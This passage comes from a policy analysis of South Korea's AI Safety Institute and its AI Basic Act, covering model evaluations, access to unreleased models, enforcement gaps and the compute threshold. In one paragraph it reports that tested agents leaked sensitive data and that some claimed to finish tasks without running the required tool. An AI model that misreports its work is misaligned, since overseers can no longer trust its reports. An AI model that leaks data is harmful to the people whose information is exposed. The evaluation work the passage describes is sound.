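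Good methods alone will not win that acceptance. Jeon Jong-hong, a standards researcher at ETRI, told 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*, that creating a document is different from creating authority. He was talking about OpenAI and Anthropic, which often call their own proposals "standards", but the remark applies equally to a young national institute.

### What the institute has published

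The first public result came on 29 December 2025. MSIT, the institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a state-backed testing body, had evaluated Kanana Essence 1.5, a Kakao language model. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that it scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3. Edaily describes the foreign models as similar in scale to Kakao's.

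Matching the models by size made the comparison fairer, but the two foreign models dated from mid-2024, so beating them is weak evidence of how Kanana compared with the best systems of late 2025. The result also does not show that Kanana was safe enough, because a ranking sets no safety threshold.

Kakao and TTA employees co-authored AssurAI, a dataset for such tests, and Kakao tried it on its commercial models while the dataset was under development. MLex says that the evaluators used Korea's own tools but does not name them. If they used AssurAI, Kakao was evaluated with a test it had helped to write. Involving a developer can make a test more realistic, but an independent evaluator should then keep a set of questions that the developer has never seen.

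Testing seems to have become part of Kakao's routine. The company has also checked the safety of open-source models with its own system and published the results. Edaily quoted its AI safety leader as saying that safety verification would become a core step in releasing a model. The state's test may have encouraged this, though Kakao had a commercial interest in publicity about safety after the flattering result.

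In May 2026 the institute published a list of the 42 models it had evaluated between January 2025 and April 2026. The list included the models' names and the kinds of test but no results. The institute had averaged more than two and a half models a month, which is fast for an office with so few evaluators. At that pace, many of the tests were probably standard sets of questions, since long trials of agents would have taken more time and computing power.

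On 15 June the institute published a report on data leaks by AI agents, which it had tested jointly with its Singaporean counterpart. According to 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, this was effectively its first report with detailed figures and recommendations. The agents received ordinary instructions, and the evaluators checked whether the agents mistakenly read, passed on or published sensitive information.

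*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the Korean scenarios. In one, an agent searches a database of software flaws, opens reports on them and writes a summary. Along the way it comes across passwords, internal network addresses and details of how to exploit the flaws. In another, the agent has to write a public article from company material that also contains customers' data and internal memos. A third tests whether the agent changes what it shares depending on the recipient.

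The evaluators found many cases in which an agent did its task well but handled the data unsafely. Some agents also reported finishing a job without running the required tool. The findings are useful to any company about to give an agent access to its files, and they show that the institute can now design its own tests. But a customer could not use them to choose a product, because the report identifies the models only as A, B and C.

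The director said that in future he would publish as much as possible unless the company concerned refused, and that some models might stay anonymous at a company's request. This is an improvement on a bare list. But the companies with the worst results have the strongest reason to refuse, so the published evaluations may look better than the full set. Canada's safety institute has argued for maximum transparency, with exceptions for details that would help an attacker or let developers train their models on the test. Under that rule, a company could not block the publication of an embarrassing score.

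### Evidence for others to act on

The institute assesses risks and supplies evidence, and companies and the government then decide whether to release a model or restrict a dangerous function. In November 2026, shortly before the institute's second anniversary, its director said that it does not approve AI products or stop their release.

There is a good case for dividing the work this way, because companies may speak more openly to scientists who cannot punish them, and evaluators who don't have to defend a ban can admit what they are unsure of. Britain's institute, the most experienced, cannot block a release either. Kim also wants specialist private companies to take over some of the testing, since testing whether a model could help make toxic chemicals requires different experts from testing whether it could make teenagers dependent on it.

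The weakness is that nobody has to act on the evidence. France's evaluation institute advises evaluators with few resources to first identify which decision their work will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. The Kanana test would have had trouble meeting that standard because Kakao had already released the model, and a poor score would not have obliged the company or MSIT to do anything.

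The institute's tests of models in the state's AI contest could matter more, because the government was choosing which teams to fund. For companies outside the contest, the consequences of a bad result depend on what MSIT can order under the AI Basic Act.

### Access to unreleased models

Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported in August that none of the institute's 42 evaluations took place before the model's release, and that Korea had no legal or institutional channel for receiving models early. In November the director said the institute had helped assess AI before Kakao and the National Assembly deployed it. The two accounts are compatible, because checking a service before it opens is different from testing a model before its developer releases it.

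Early access matters because a company cannot recall copies of a model once people have downloaded it. Evaluators who use the public version of a closed model also face its safeguards. If they fail to get a dangerous answer, they may not learn whether the model is incapable of producing one or its safeguards blocked it. Lee's office said the institute's equipment was inadequate for testing models without safeguards, so the evaluators would have struggled even with permission.

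Early access lets government evaluators in the United States and Britain test AI models before release. Five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, take part in evaluations by the American government's testing centre. In August the White House discussed giving government evaluators up to 30 days with the riskiest closed models. The British institute received an OpenAI model before release and set it a 32-stage attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in two of ten attempts.

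MSIT did not tell Money Today whether it would introduce such a system. It replied that Korea was ahead in publishing results after release. Britain, it said, had published only two such evaluations, both with the United States, and Japan, Singapore and several others had published none. Public results are valuable, but they don't replace early ones, because a warning published after release comes too late to keep a dangerous model off the market.

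Kim was franker in November, saying that companies do not invite the institute to test their models just because it wants to. He said it would have to secure access through diplomacy and legal arrangements while improving its skills.

The diplomacy has produced agreements with all three leading American developers. MSIT signed a memorandum with Google DeepMind in April 2026. In June, MSIT signed one with Anthropic, and the institute signed one with OpenAI. Digital Today reports that the institute and OpenAI will share evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields, and exchange technical information for tests that reflect the Korean language and society. OpenAI had already signed such memorandums with the American, British and Japanese institutes. The Anthropic agreement covers attack tests on agents, the risk of misuse in Korean and the exchange of information about cyber threats.

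None of the reported terms gives the institute a right to see an unreleased model, and the OpenAI memorandum left specific tasks and a timetable for later talks. Korea can offer developers Korean-language tests to find faults that their own staff would miss. That gives developers a reason to cooperate on Korean-language testing, but much less reason to let Korea examine a new model for dangerous cyber abilities, since American and British evaluators are already doing so.

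Korean evaluators may need permission from the US government as well as from the developer. In June the US placed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5. Ha Jung-woo, vice-chairman of the presidential council on AI strategy, warned that such controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

Kim nevertheless hopes that Korea can one day evaluate models for the United States and China, neither of which is likely to let the other inspect its most important systems. He called this an optimistic scenario that depends on Korea first acquiring frontier technology and better evaluation skills. China would also have to accept an ally of the United States as a neutral judge. In August he told British officials, who coordinate the network, that Korea would actively join an international evaluation scheme run jointly by the institutes.

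Naver, Kakao and the other domestic developers are subject to Korean law, and several want public money or processors. The state could require them to provide models before release, by statute or as a condition of support, so diplomatic difficulties do not explain the lack of early access to Korean models.

### One host for the evaluator and a developer

In August 2025 ETRI began work on a large AI model in a consortium led by NC AI, a company from the games industry. The consortium was one of five teams that MSIT had chosen for its national AI model project. ETRI says it is the only government-funded research institute selected to take part, and describes the work as a step towards national AI sovereignty. Its researchers were training a model with 100 billion parameters, using computers and data provided by state agencies.

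Korea's AI Safety Institute, which belongs to ETRI, carried out safety evaluations for the same project. One part of ETRI was therefore competing as a member of the NC AI team while another was testing the competitors. Nothing suggests that the evaluators favoured that team. But a rival with a poor result could reasonably have questioned their independence, and so could the public if ETRI's model had done well.

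The most useful safeguards would be giving the institute control over its own hiring and budget, and requiring outsiders to test any model in which ETRI has a stake. ETRI announced its part in the consortium without mentioning any separation from the safety institute. Lee Jeong-heon wants the National Assembly to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute legal independence, with its own budget and power over appointments. The institute presumably lacks these now, since he is proposing them.

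MSIT ran the contest itself, so ETRI did not choose the winners, which was a partial safeguard. The direct conflict of interest lasted only while the NC AI team was in the competition. But ETRI will keep developing its own models, including a Korean-language model called Eagle, and the conflict could return whenever the institute tests one of them or a competitor's model.

The nuclear cable scandal of 2013 was a more serious version of this problem, since the firm that approved the tests belonged to the same group as the reactor operator. The AI institute's conflict of interest is milder because ETRI is a research laboratory and earns little from selling AI. But ETRI's reputation and future research grants still depend partly on how well its models perform.

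Moving the institute out of ETRI would leave it under MSIT, which has a larger stake in the national models than ETRI does. People in the industry told 이 that the institute had been slow to publish results partly because they might expose the gap between foreign models and ministry-funded ones. This is an outside guess about motives, but it suggests that a separate budget would protect the institute better if its director could also publish results without the ministry's consent.

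### The shielded test site and the incident portal

The institute has asked the government for a test facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share. If an AI agent tried to attack another system during a test, the damage could not spread outside the facility. The institute would supply the machines and testing tools, which smaller developers may not be able to afford.

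The facility could also ease the access problem at home. To use it, a company would have to bring in its model, perhaps months before release, and the evaluators could learn from the results. This would revive the old exchange of state equipment for cooperation, provided that the institute required companies to share those results as a condition of entry. If companies could keep the results to themselves, the facility would be useful to them but would give the state little oversight.

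The institute is also preparing for accidents that happen after AI systems are released. It plans to open an AI safety portal, as early as the beginning of 2027, where people can report harm and get information or a referral to the responsible agency. On 12 November 2026, the institute and MSIT enlisted 80 volunteers as "AI safety keepers" to report errors and dangers. The institute checks their reports, uses them in its research and passes them to the companies concerned.

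Kim supports the portal because agents can harm people who have never used them. An agent working for one person may delete another's files or spend someone else's money. These victims have no contract with the developer and no seat in the consortium, but a public channel would at least let them report the harm to the institute.

A complaint alone is not enough to find the cause of an accident. To tell whether the user gave a bad instruction or the model made a mistake, investigators need the agent's log, which records the instructions it received and the actions it took. Kim has proposed procedures for reporting accidents and sharing such information, including when an accident abroad harms someone in Korea. Unless the law requires the company involved to hand over the log, that company can decide how much investigators learn.

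## The AI Basic Act of December 2024: promotion and regulation in one law

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, a month after Korea's AI Safety Institute opened. The failed bill of 2023 would have put safety duties only on particular uses of AI. The Act kept duties of that kind and added one for developers of very large models, regardless of their use. It also let MSIT investigate companies and order them to comply, but MSIT can fine a developer for neglecting the new safety duty only after the developer has disobeyed an order. Most of the Act is about other things, chiefly helping the AI industry grow.

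### How nineteen bills became one

The Assembly elected in April 2024 started again with 19 bills. Members of the ruling People Power Party introduced five, opposition members introduced twelve, and members from both sides introduced two, according to a note on the Act by the law firm Shin & Kim.

Sangchul Park reports in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026) that MSIT had one of its agencies draft an AI law and convened four successive task forces of lawyers and other experts between 2020 and 2023. Korean ministries can introduce bills, but they often leave this to lawmakers, whose bills need no advance public notice or study of regulatory costs. Park, who argued against the European model in 2023, advised the ministry in 2021 and later worked with the presidential council on AI strategy. He therefore knows the process well but also has a stake in the argument.

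The Assembly's science and broadcasting committee merged the bills on 26 November. Parties choose the committee's members with broadcasting in mind, because it is among the most bitterly contested subjects in Korean politics. Eleven of the twenty members were former journalists, and three had a background in science or technology. Park blames this lack of expertise for drafting errors, such as two clauses on labelling AI content that largely repeat each other. Oh Byoung-il of Jinbonet complained in an article for APC that the bill went through only two subcommittee meetings.

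On 3 December President Yoon declared martial law, which he soon withdrew, and on 14 December the Assembly impeached him. Work on the AI bill continued throughout. On 11 December MSIT's minister, Yoo Sang-im, urged the Assembly to pass it quickly for the good of the country. On 17 December the chairman of the judiciary committee proposed passing it first and fixing any unfinished parts by amendment. Both main parties then voted for it.

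### What each side gained and lost

Civic groups had helped stop the 2023 bill over its rule that AI products be allowed first and regulated later. Lawmakers dropped that rule in the 2024 Act, but this changed less than it seemed to, because no article requires companies to get approval before launching an AI product.

The National Human Rights Commission had asked for a power to suspend high-risk systems. The Act grants a similar power by letting MSIT order a company to stop a breach. The Commission did not get an independent regulator or compulsory human rights impact assessments. Civic groups also failed to win a ban, like the one in European law, on the most dangerous uses of AI. Lawmakers added an exemption for AI used solely for defence or national security.

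The Act gave companies a legal basis for state help with data, data centres, training and exports, and it kept fines low. In return, companies accepted Korea's first general statutory duties for AI. Lawmakers also renamed "high-risk AI" as "high-impact AI", a term from a Canadian bill that later lapsed. American companies had been lobbying since 2021 through the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. Park writes that Seoul weighed these companies' views carefully because it wanted to avoid trade disputes and keep access to American technology.

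MSIT gained the most because it became the lead authority for AI across the whole economy. Park describes its method as "logrolling", or winning votes by combining what each group wants into one package. Ministry officials implied to him that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promotion and accepted regulation to win support from civic groups and progressive lawmakers.

This is one scholar's report of informal remarks, but it fits the contents of the Act. It also suggests that the habit of promoting industry had mixed effects on safety. Parties that might have ignored a bill containing only safety duties were glad to pass one that also supported AI companies, but the bargain gave those companies and their ministry a strong say in how much force the duties would have.

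### The Act chapter by chapter

The first article defines the Act's purpose, in a single sentence, as protecting rights and dignity and improving the quality of life "while strengthening national competitiveness". This wording comes from CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation from a Georgetown University research centre. The official English version from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) has 46 articles in six chapters.

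| Chapter | Articles | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General provisions | 5 | Purpose, definitions, scope |
| 2. Governance | 7 | Basic plan, presidential council, AI Policy Center, AI Safety Institute |
| 3. Technology and industry | 17 | Research, training data, small firms, start-ups, specialists, exports, data centres |
| 4. Ethics and trustworthiness | 10 | Ethics principles, certification, duties on companies |
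| 5. Supplementary provisions | 5 | Funding, statistics, delegation, investigations |
| 6. Penalties | 2 | Penalties and administrative fines |

Chapters 2 and 3 follow the usual design of a Korean basic act. MSIT writes an AI basic plan every three years. The president chairs the council that reviews it, and most of the council's members come from outside government. If the council recommends changing a law or system, the ministry concerned must draw up a plan for doing so. Chapter 3's provisions on companies mainly offer them help, with priority for small ones.

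Seungmin Helen Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a paper for the Stimson Center in Washington, reports that lawmakers put the share of the Act devoted to promoting industry at 80 to 90 per cent. In the official text, Articles 31 to 36 place duties on companies, and Articles 40 and 43 let MSIT enforce them. Those eight articles are 17 per cent of the Act's 46, so the lawmakers' figure is roughly right as the share of the Act that does not regulate companies.

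That figure is too high as a measure of promotion. The other 38 articles include definitions, ethics principles and the legal basis for the safety institute. Only chapter 3 and Article 37, on funding, are plainly about building the industry, and together they make up 39 per cent. The number of articles is also a poor measure of their effect, since one article with a heavy fine can matter more to a company than a dozen offering help. Still, the balance has moved further towards promotion since the Act passed. By January 2026, amendments had added three articles, all in chapter 3. One lets the state help pay for AI products and services, and the other two concern research institutes.

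The Act departs from older basic acts in Chapter 4. AI counts as high-impact only if it operates in a listed area, such as energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, criminal investigation, hiring, lending, public services or schools. A company must check in advance whether its product is high-impact, and may ask MSIT to confirm. If it is, the company must manage the risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, assign people to oversee the system and keep records. It must also "endeavor" to assess the effect on basic rights beforehand, and public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed this way. For high-impact and generative AI, the company must tell users in advance that the product uses AI. It must also label generated output and clearly mark sound, images and video that people could mistake for real.

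### From safety duty to fine

Article 32 requires frontier developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life, and to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents. It applies to high-performance AI, defined by a minimum amount of training computation that the government later set at 10^26 operations. Developers must submit the results to MSIT, which decides the detailed methods.

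Park traces Article 32 to the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and partly to SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed. Samsung and Naver had promised in Seoul to assess and reduce risks, and Article 32 made this a legal duty. It left out their promises to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to stop development if no safeguard was good enough.

If a company trains a model large enough to qualify and releases it without checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, the law works in four steps.

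1. MSIT discovers or suspects a breach, or someone reports one. If the company has submitted no results, that alone should make officials suspicious.
2. Under Article 40, MSIT investigates. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains, officials can demand data, visit the company and examine its records.
3. If they confirm the breach, MSIT can issue a corrective order, for instance to carry out the missing assessment.
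4. If the company disobeys, MSIT can fine it up to 30 million won, about $20,000, under Article 43.

Article 43 allows fines on three grounds, according to Shin & Kim: failing to tell users in advance about high-impact or generative AI, failing to appoint a representative in Korea if the company is a large foreign provider, and disobeying an order under Article 40. Breaching Article 32 is not one of them, so MSIT cannot directly fine a frontier developer for skipping its risk assessment, though it can directly fine a company for not telling users that its chatbot is AI.

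Ordering a company to comply before fining it is reasonable when the duty is new and loosely worded. The company may disagree in good faith with officials about how far it had to reduce a risk, and they can use the order to specify what they want. But a company faces only an investigation and an order for its first breach, and an order cannot recall a dangerous model that people have already downloaded.

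Article 32 comes much closer to meeting the four conditions for an enforceable requirement than the ethics standards of 2020 did. It specifies who must comply, but it is less specific about what they must do, because the Act does not define how much risk is too much. MSIT can check compliance through companies' mandatory reports and by inspecting their records. These powers do not clearly extend to testing unreleased models, so they do not solve the safety institute's problem of access.

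The penalty is the weakest part. The fine of thirty million won is less than an engineer's annual pay, and proper safety tests could easily cost more. The corrective order may matter more than the fine that backs it. In 1985 the finance minister broke up the Kukje business group without statutory authority, whereas MSIT now has a clear legal basis for its orders. A public finding that a company had ignored safety law could also worry investors and foreign customers, though it is hard to judge how much before it has happened.

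The closest European equivalent is much tougher. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches the safety duties themselves, without first issuing an order. Fifteen million euros is roughly 870 times the Korean maximum. For a developer with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the European ceiling would be 300 million euros.

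Comparisons of the two laws often use an even higher European figure. Lee cites 35 million euros, and Choi, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, cites 7 per cent of turnover. Both figures are from the ceiling for prohibited uses of AI, a category the Korean Act does not have.

Other Korean laws allow much larger fines. The Personal Information Protection Commission's 2025 fine on SK Telecom was almost 4,500 times the maximum under the AI Basic Act. MSIT is used to smaller sums. In November 2024 it fined Meta 5 million won, about $3,400, for failing to report an Instagram outage (Ko, Kim and colleagues, *TMT 2025*, 2025). The ministry's first penalty under new rules on service failures showed that it was willing to act against a large foreign company, but the amount could hardly have mattered to Meta.

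### One ministry to promote and regulate

MSIT writes the AI plan and runs many of the support programmes. It also oversees the safety institute, decides whether a system counts as high-impact AI in doubtful cases, and investigates and fines companies. Korea had separated promotion from regulation in nuclear power and personal data, but lawmakers gave MSIT both roles for AI.

Practical arguments support giving MSIT the lead. The health ministry understands medical devices and the transport ministry understands cars, but a general-purpose model belongs to no single industry. MSIT already has officials who follow such models and public laboratories that can test them. A new regulator would have to compete for the same few specialists, and South Korea's safety institute had only six technical evaluators in 2026. A single lead ministry can also reduce the overlap that troubled research policy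 in the 1980s.

Companies may be more open with a ministry they already work with. Officials who have helped a developer obtain data or processors know something about its costs, so they can better judge whether a test the developer calls impossible is merely expensive. Peter Evans thought such close ties were useful as long as officials could still refuse what firms wanted.

The think tank ITIF, which favours lighter regulation, supports combining AI strategy, promotion and regulation in one law. Its paper *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* credits South Korea with being the first country to do so. The paper argues that central direction is a strategic advantage because the government can steer money and talent to its priorities without scattering them among ministries. It also warns that a flaw in one part of the law can now damage the others, and finds most of the flaws in the regulatory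 part.

ITIF considers training compute a poor predictor of risk and would remove it from Article 32. It would instead have the safety institute test systems after release, monitor failures and publish its findings. For high-impact AI, ITIF wants ministries to set measurable results for their own sectors in place of self-assessments and documents. It would also drop compulsory labels, which it considers technically fragile.

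A regulator would certainly learn more from testing how a system performs than from reading a company's description of its own procedures, and sector ministries make sense for hospital software or credit scoring. But both proposals fit frontier models less well. No sector ministry is responsible for a model that can write software and answer questions about viruses, and the institute now tests models only after release, when a warning may come too late.

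ITIF's praise for combining promotion and regulation in one law only weakly supports giving both jobs to one ministry, because the Assembly could have passed the same statute and assigned enforcement to a separate commission. ITIF also thinks the Act centralises too much regulatory power, and wants the presidential council to lose its power to make ministries change their rules.

The main objection to MSIT's double role is that promoting AI and regulating it can conflict. If a Korean company trained a model large enough to fall under Article 32, the ministry would probably have spent years encouraging that work. Ordering the company to correct the model could delay a success the ministry wanted to announce. When the Act took effect in January 2026, MSIT stressed "minimum necessary regulation" and the growth of the AI industry in its press release.

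The conflict showed early, in April 2025, when Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported that the government might add exceptions to Article 40. Companies had warned that a single investigation could cripple a start-up, and malicious complaints could indeed seriously damage a small company. But few start-ups could afford to train a high-performance model, and MSIT can fine a company for breaching Article 32 only by going through Article 40. An exception for small firms would therefore have to be narrow to keep Article 32's duty on frontier models enforceable.

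Park worries more about bureaucratic ambition than about the law being too lenient. The part of MSIT responsible for AI descends from the old communications ministry, which ran the CDMA project. Park argues that this bureaucracy has extended its control over decades from the post to telephones, the internet and now AI, and that it chose a law covering every industry partly to beat rival ministries. He acknowledges that it was also under pressure to act, because the Korean public blames the government when an accident happens and there is no law to punish those responsible.

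The two criticisms are compatible. A ministry can want authority over a technology without wanting to use it against the companies it supports, and a broad law with small fines allows both. The small fines also make the conflict of interest worse. The nuclear regulator could shut down reactors, and the data regulator can fine a company a share of its revenue, so either can hurt a company that resists. MSIT's fines are too small to do that, so it depends more on companies' goodwill, which it already has good reason to protect because it also promotes them.

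### What people harmed by AI can claim

The Act distinguishes between a "user", who receives an AI product or service, and an "affected person", whose life, safety or basic rights it significantly affects. Oh welcomed the second definition but complained that the Act gives affected people no rights or remedies. He slightly overstated this, because Article 3 includes a general principle that they should be able to get a clear explanation of how AI reached a result, as far as that is feasible. But the Act sets no penalty for breaching this principle and provides no way to claim compensation.

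Suppose an employer buys software that rejects a job applicant. On MSIT's reading, the employer is the user and the applicant is only an affected person. The supplier therefore owes its duties of notice and user protection to the employer, who chose the software and can negotiate a contract. Park and Oh disagree about much else, but both think this reading is mistaken. Park points out that environmental law protects everyone exposed to a hazard, including people who never bought the product. The Act's only duty designed for affected people is the impact assessment, which companies only have to make an effort to carry out.

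A case from January 2026 shows how little the Act can do for such people. Grok, the AI model of the American company xAI, could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. Lee notes that the Act would not protect the people in the pictures and would only require a label. She adds that xAI could be fined for omitting the label, but Article 43 allows a fine only after the company has disobeyed an order to add it. Korean criminal law is much stricter. Since a 2024 amendment, making sexually explicit deepfakes has carried a sentence of up to seven years in prison, but the law punishes the person who makes the image.

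Victims of a cyberattack carried out with a frontier model would be in a similar position. Article 32 requires the developer to report to MSIT, but gives victims no right to see the report. They can tell the ministry that they suspect a breach, and it may investigate, but Article 40 does not require it to.

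## Writing the rules: the compute threshold and the grace period, 2025 to January 2026

The AI Basic Act left open how large a model had to be before its developer owed safety duties, and how soon MSIT would punish a breach. The ministry spent much of 2025 deciding both. It set the threshold at 10^26 training operations and promised to defer most investigations and fines for at least a year. When the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the government believed that no model in the world was large and risky enough to fall under the frontier safety duty.

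### Which layers of the rules bind companies

Korean acts usually leave the details to the government. The president issues an enforcement decree, the responsible ministry issues notices on technical matters, and officials publish guidelines with examples and forms.

| Layer | Issued by | Binding? | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | National Assembly | Yes | The duty to assess and reduce risks, prepare for accidents and report to MSIT |
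| Enforcement decree | President | Yes | Which models the duty covers |
| Safety notice | MSIT | Yes, once issued | How to carry out the duty, and by when |
| Safety guidelines | MSIT | No | Methods, examples and forms |

The guidelines are not binding, but MSIT intends them to influence how companies comply, according to *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a summary of the September 2025 drafts by the American law firm Baker Botts. They are much like the old administrative guidance, except that they are public. Officials may still ask a company that ignores a guideline to explain how else it meets its duties.

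MSIT was still consulting on a draft of the notice on 24 August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect, when the Business Software Alliance asked it to wait until a working group had finished reviewing the whole law. Until MSIT issues the notice, a frontier developer has a legal duty to manage risk, but the detailed instructions for doing so are only advice.

### "Minimum necessary" regulation

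On 8 September 2025 MSIT presented its draft decree to the presidential council on AI strategy. More than 80 private-sector experts had worked on the rules in a task force, and the ministry had collected opinions at 74 meetings, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. An official promised "only the minimum necessary regulations". The ministry released its plans for the notices and guidelines on 17 September. It later opened a formal comment period on the decree, which ran for 40 days, from 12 November to 22 December, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*.

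Part of the minimum approach was to avoid making companies do the same work twice. The Ministry of Science and ICT's press release *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that a company meeting a similar duty under another law, such as the one on digital medical products, would be treated as complying with the matching duty under the AI Basic Act. A hospital supplier, for example, would not need to write two risk plans for one device. The rule would make little difference to general-purpose models, which have no sector law of their own. The ministry also promised to help pay for certification and impact assessments.

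The guidelines also narrowed the category of high-impact AI. Eichen, writing for IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, found that a hiring or lending system generally falls outside the category if a person with proper authority reviews its output and makes the final decision. Human review counts for less in some sectors, and not at all for medical devices. In January 2026 the government said that no Korean service yet qualified as high-impact, though highly automated cars might later (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). A court could still read the Act more broadly, because neither the guidelines nor MSIT's decisions on individual systems bind judges.

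### The test for high-performance AI

The final decree has three conditions for the frontier safety duty, as Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) sets out, and a model must meet all of them:

1. Its developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations in total to train it.
2. It applies the most advanced AI technology.
3. It is likely to have widespread and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety and basic rights.

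A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a decimal point. The threshold is the total number of operations used in training, but several accounts describe it as a speed, partly because the abbreviations for the total (FLOPs) and for operations per second (FLOPS) look almost the same. The English text of the ministry's November press release includes "per second", though its attachment gives the correct unit, and Eichen repeats the mistake. A cluster of processors that sustained 10^20 operations a second would reach the total in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. If the threshold were a speed, a developer would need a million such clusters running at once to reach it.

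The second and third conditions were originally in the draft safety notice, where the Business Software Alliance found them in December. MSIT then moved them into the decree. This gave companies some stability, because the ministry can rewrite a notice by itself but needs the president to issue a new decree.

These two conditions also make the duty easier to escape. Nobody has defined how advanced a technology must be to count as the most advanced. The third condition is circular, because a company must assess a model only if it could do widespread harm, but needs the assessment to find out whether it could. A developer that believed its model was harmless might conclude that it had nothing to assess. European law avoids this problem by presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk unless the provider shows otherwise.

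The compute threshold in the 2026 draft notice covers all computing related to training, from preparing the data to fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). But companies may leave out operations that did not substantially contribute to the model's performance. As the alliance complained, the draft does not define a substantial contribution, so a developer just above the threshold could use the exception to argue that it falls below.

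According to Baker Botts, the draft guidelines let a developer calculate total compute from the model's design, estimate it statistically or add it up from hardware logs. Logs are the best evidence of what the machines actually did, but they belong to the developer, so outsiders usually have to calculate the total from the model's design.

### How large a model would have to be

The usual calculation is:

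training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the calculation counts only these "active" parameters.

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or about an eighth of the threshold. To reach 10^26 on the same number of tokens, the model would need about 833 billion active parameters.

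SK Telecom's A.X K1, a real Korean model of the time, was much further from the threshold. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active, trained on about 10 trillion tokens. That works out to roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, or one fiftieth of the threshold. Fine-tuning would add far too little to close the gap. Even if all 519 billion parameters had been active, the total would have been about 3.1 × 10^25, less than a third of the decree's threshold.

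MSIT defended its threshold of 10^26 by citing California's law on frontier AI, which uses the same figure. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* instead traces the number to an American national security memorandum. MSIT could also have chosen the European threshold of 10^25, which would have covered more models.

The National Human Rights Commission recommended a threshold of 10^25, partly because no Korean model reached the higher figure. The lower threshold would have covered the 100-billion-parameter example above but would not have affected SK Telecom at first, because its A.X K1 used only about a fifth of that amount. It would mainly have affected American and Chinese developers, and any Korean company that later trained a model several times larger.

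### Does any model qualify?

No model is publicly known to meet all three conditions. In September 2025 the government said that no model in Korea or abroad had reached 10^26, but it expected some to do so soon. In January 2026 it still believed that no existing model met the criteria.

The claim about foreign models was open to doubt. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, had estimated in 2025 that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4. Developers rarely publish their totals, so such estimates can be well off. A model can also reach the threshold but fail one of the other conditions. But MSIT had the power to demand records, so once the Act was in force it could have asked xAI instead of relying on belief.

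Later evidence raised a different problem with the compute threshold. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high and better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities.

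Kaplan wrote "most", so one or more Claude models may have crossed the threshold. Even so, his statement means that a company can build one of the most capable models in the world without coming under South Korea's frontier safety duty. The ministry had expected models to reach its threshold as they grew, but better algorithms make that less likely because they let developers get more capability from the same computing.

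Like ITIF, the Business Software Alliance thought that training compute was a poor guide to risk. It warned in December 2025 that a fixed threshold would soon be out of date. Kaplan's figures support these criticisms, although the alliance also wanted fewer obligations for its members.

A compute threshold still has one great advantage, because a developer can tell before training begins whether the law will apply. Measuring dangerous abilities instead would require someone to test the model, and Korea's AI Safety Institute had no right to see models before release. MSIT could have kept the threshold and also covered smaller models that scored high on tests of dangerous abilities, such as cyberattack skills. The draft decree did let the ministry add risk factors as technology advanced, but only for models already above 10^26, so the added factors could only shrink the category.

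### What a covered developer would have to do

The guidelines are much more detailed than the Act. In Eichen's account, the developer first runs a programme to find risks, including security flaws, bias and possible misuse, using research, past accidents and red-team tests, and updates it every quarter. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams then judges how likely and how serious each risk is. After taking measures to reduce a risk, the developer repeats the assessment to check that they worked. Riskier cases need approval at a higher level.

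When Naver dropped its own quarterly evaluations in July 2026, these guidelines already recommended something similar. No rule prevented Naver from doing this, because the guidelines were not binding and none of its models was known to meet the compute threshold.

The developer would send MSIT its results within three months of determining that a model met the conditions, and again within a month if a change increased the risk or new risks were found. Because the three months would run from that determination, rather than from the start of training or the day of release, a model could be in public use for weeks before the ministry received anything about it.

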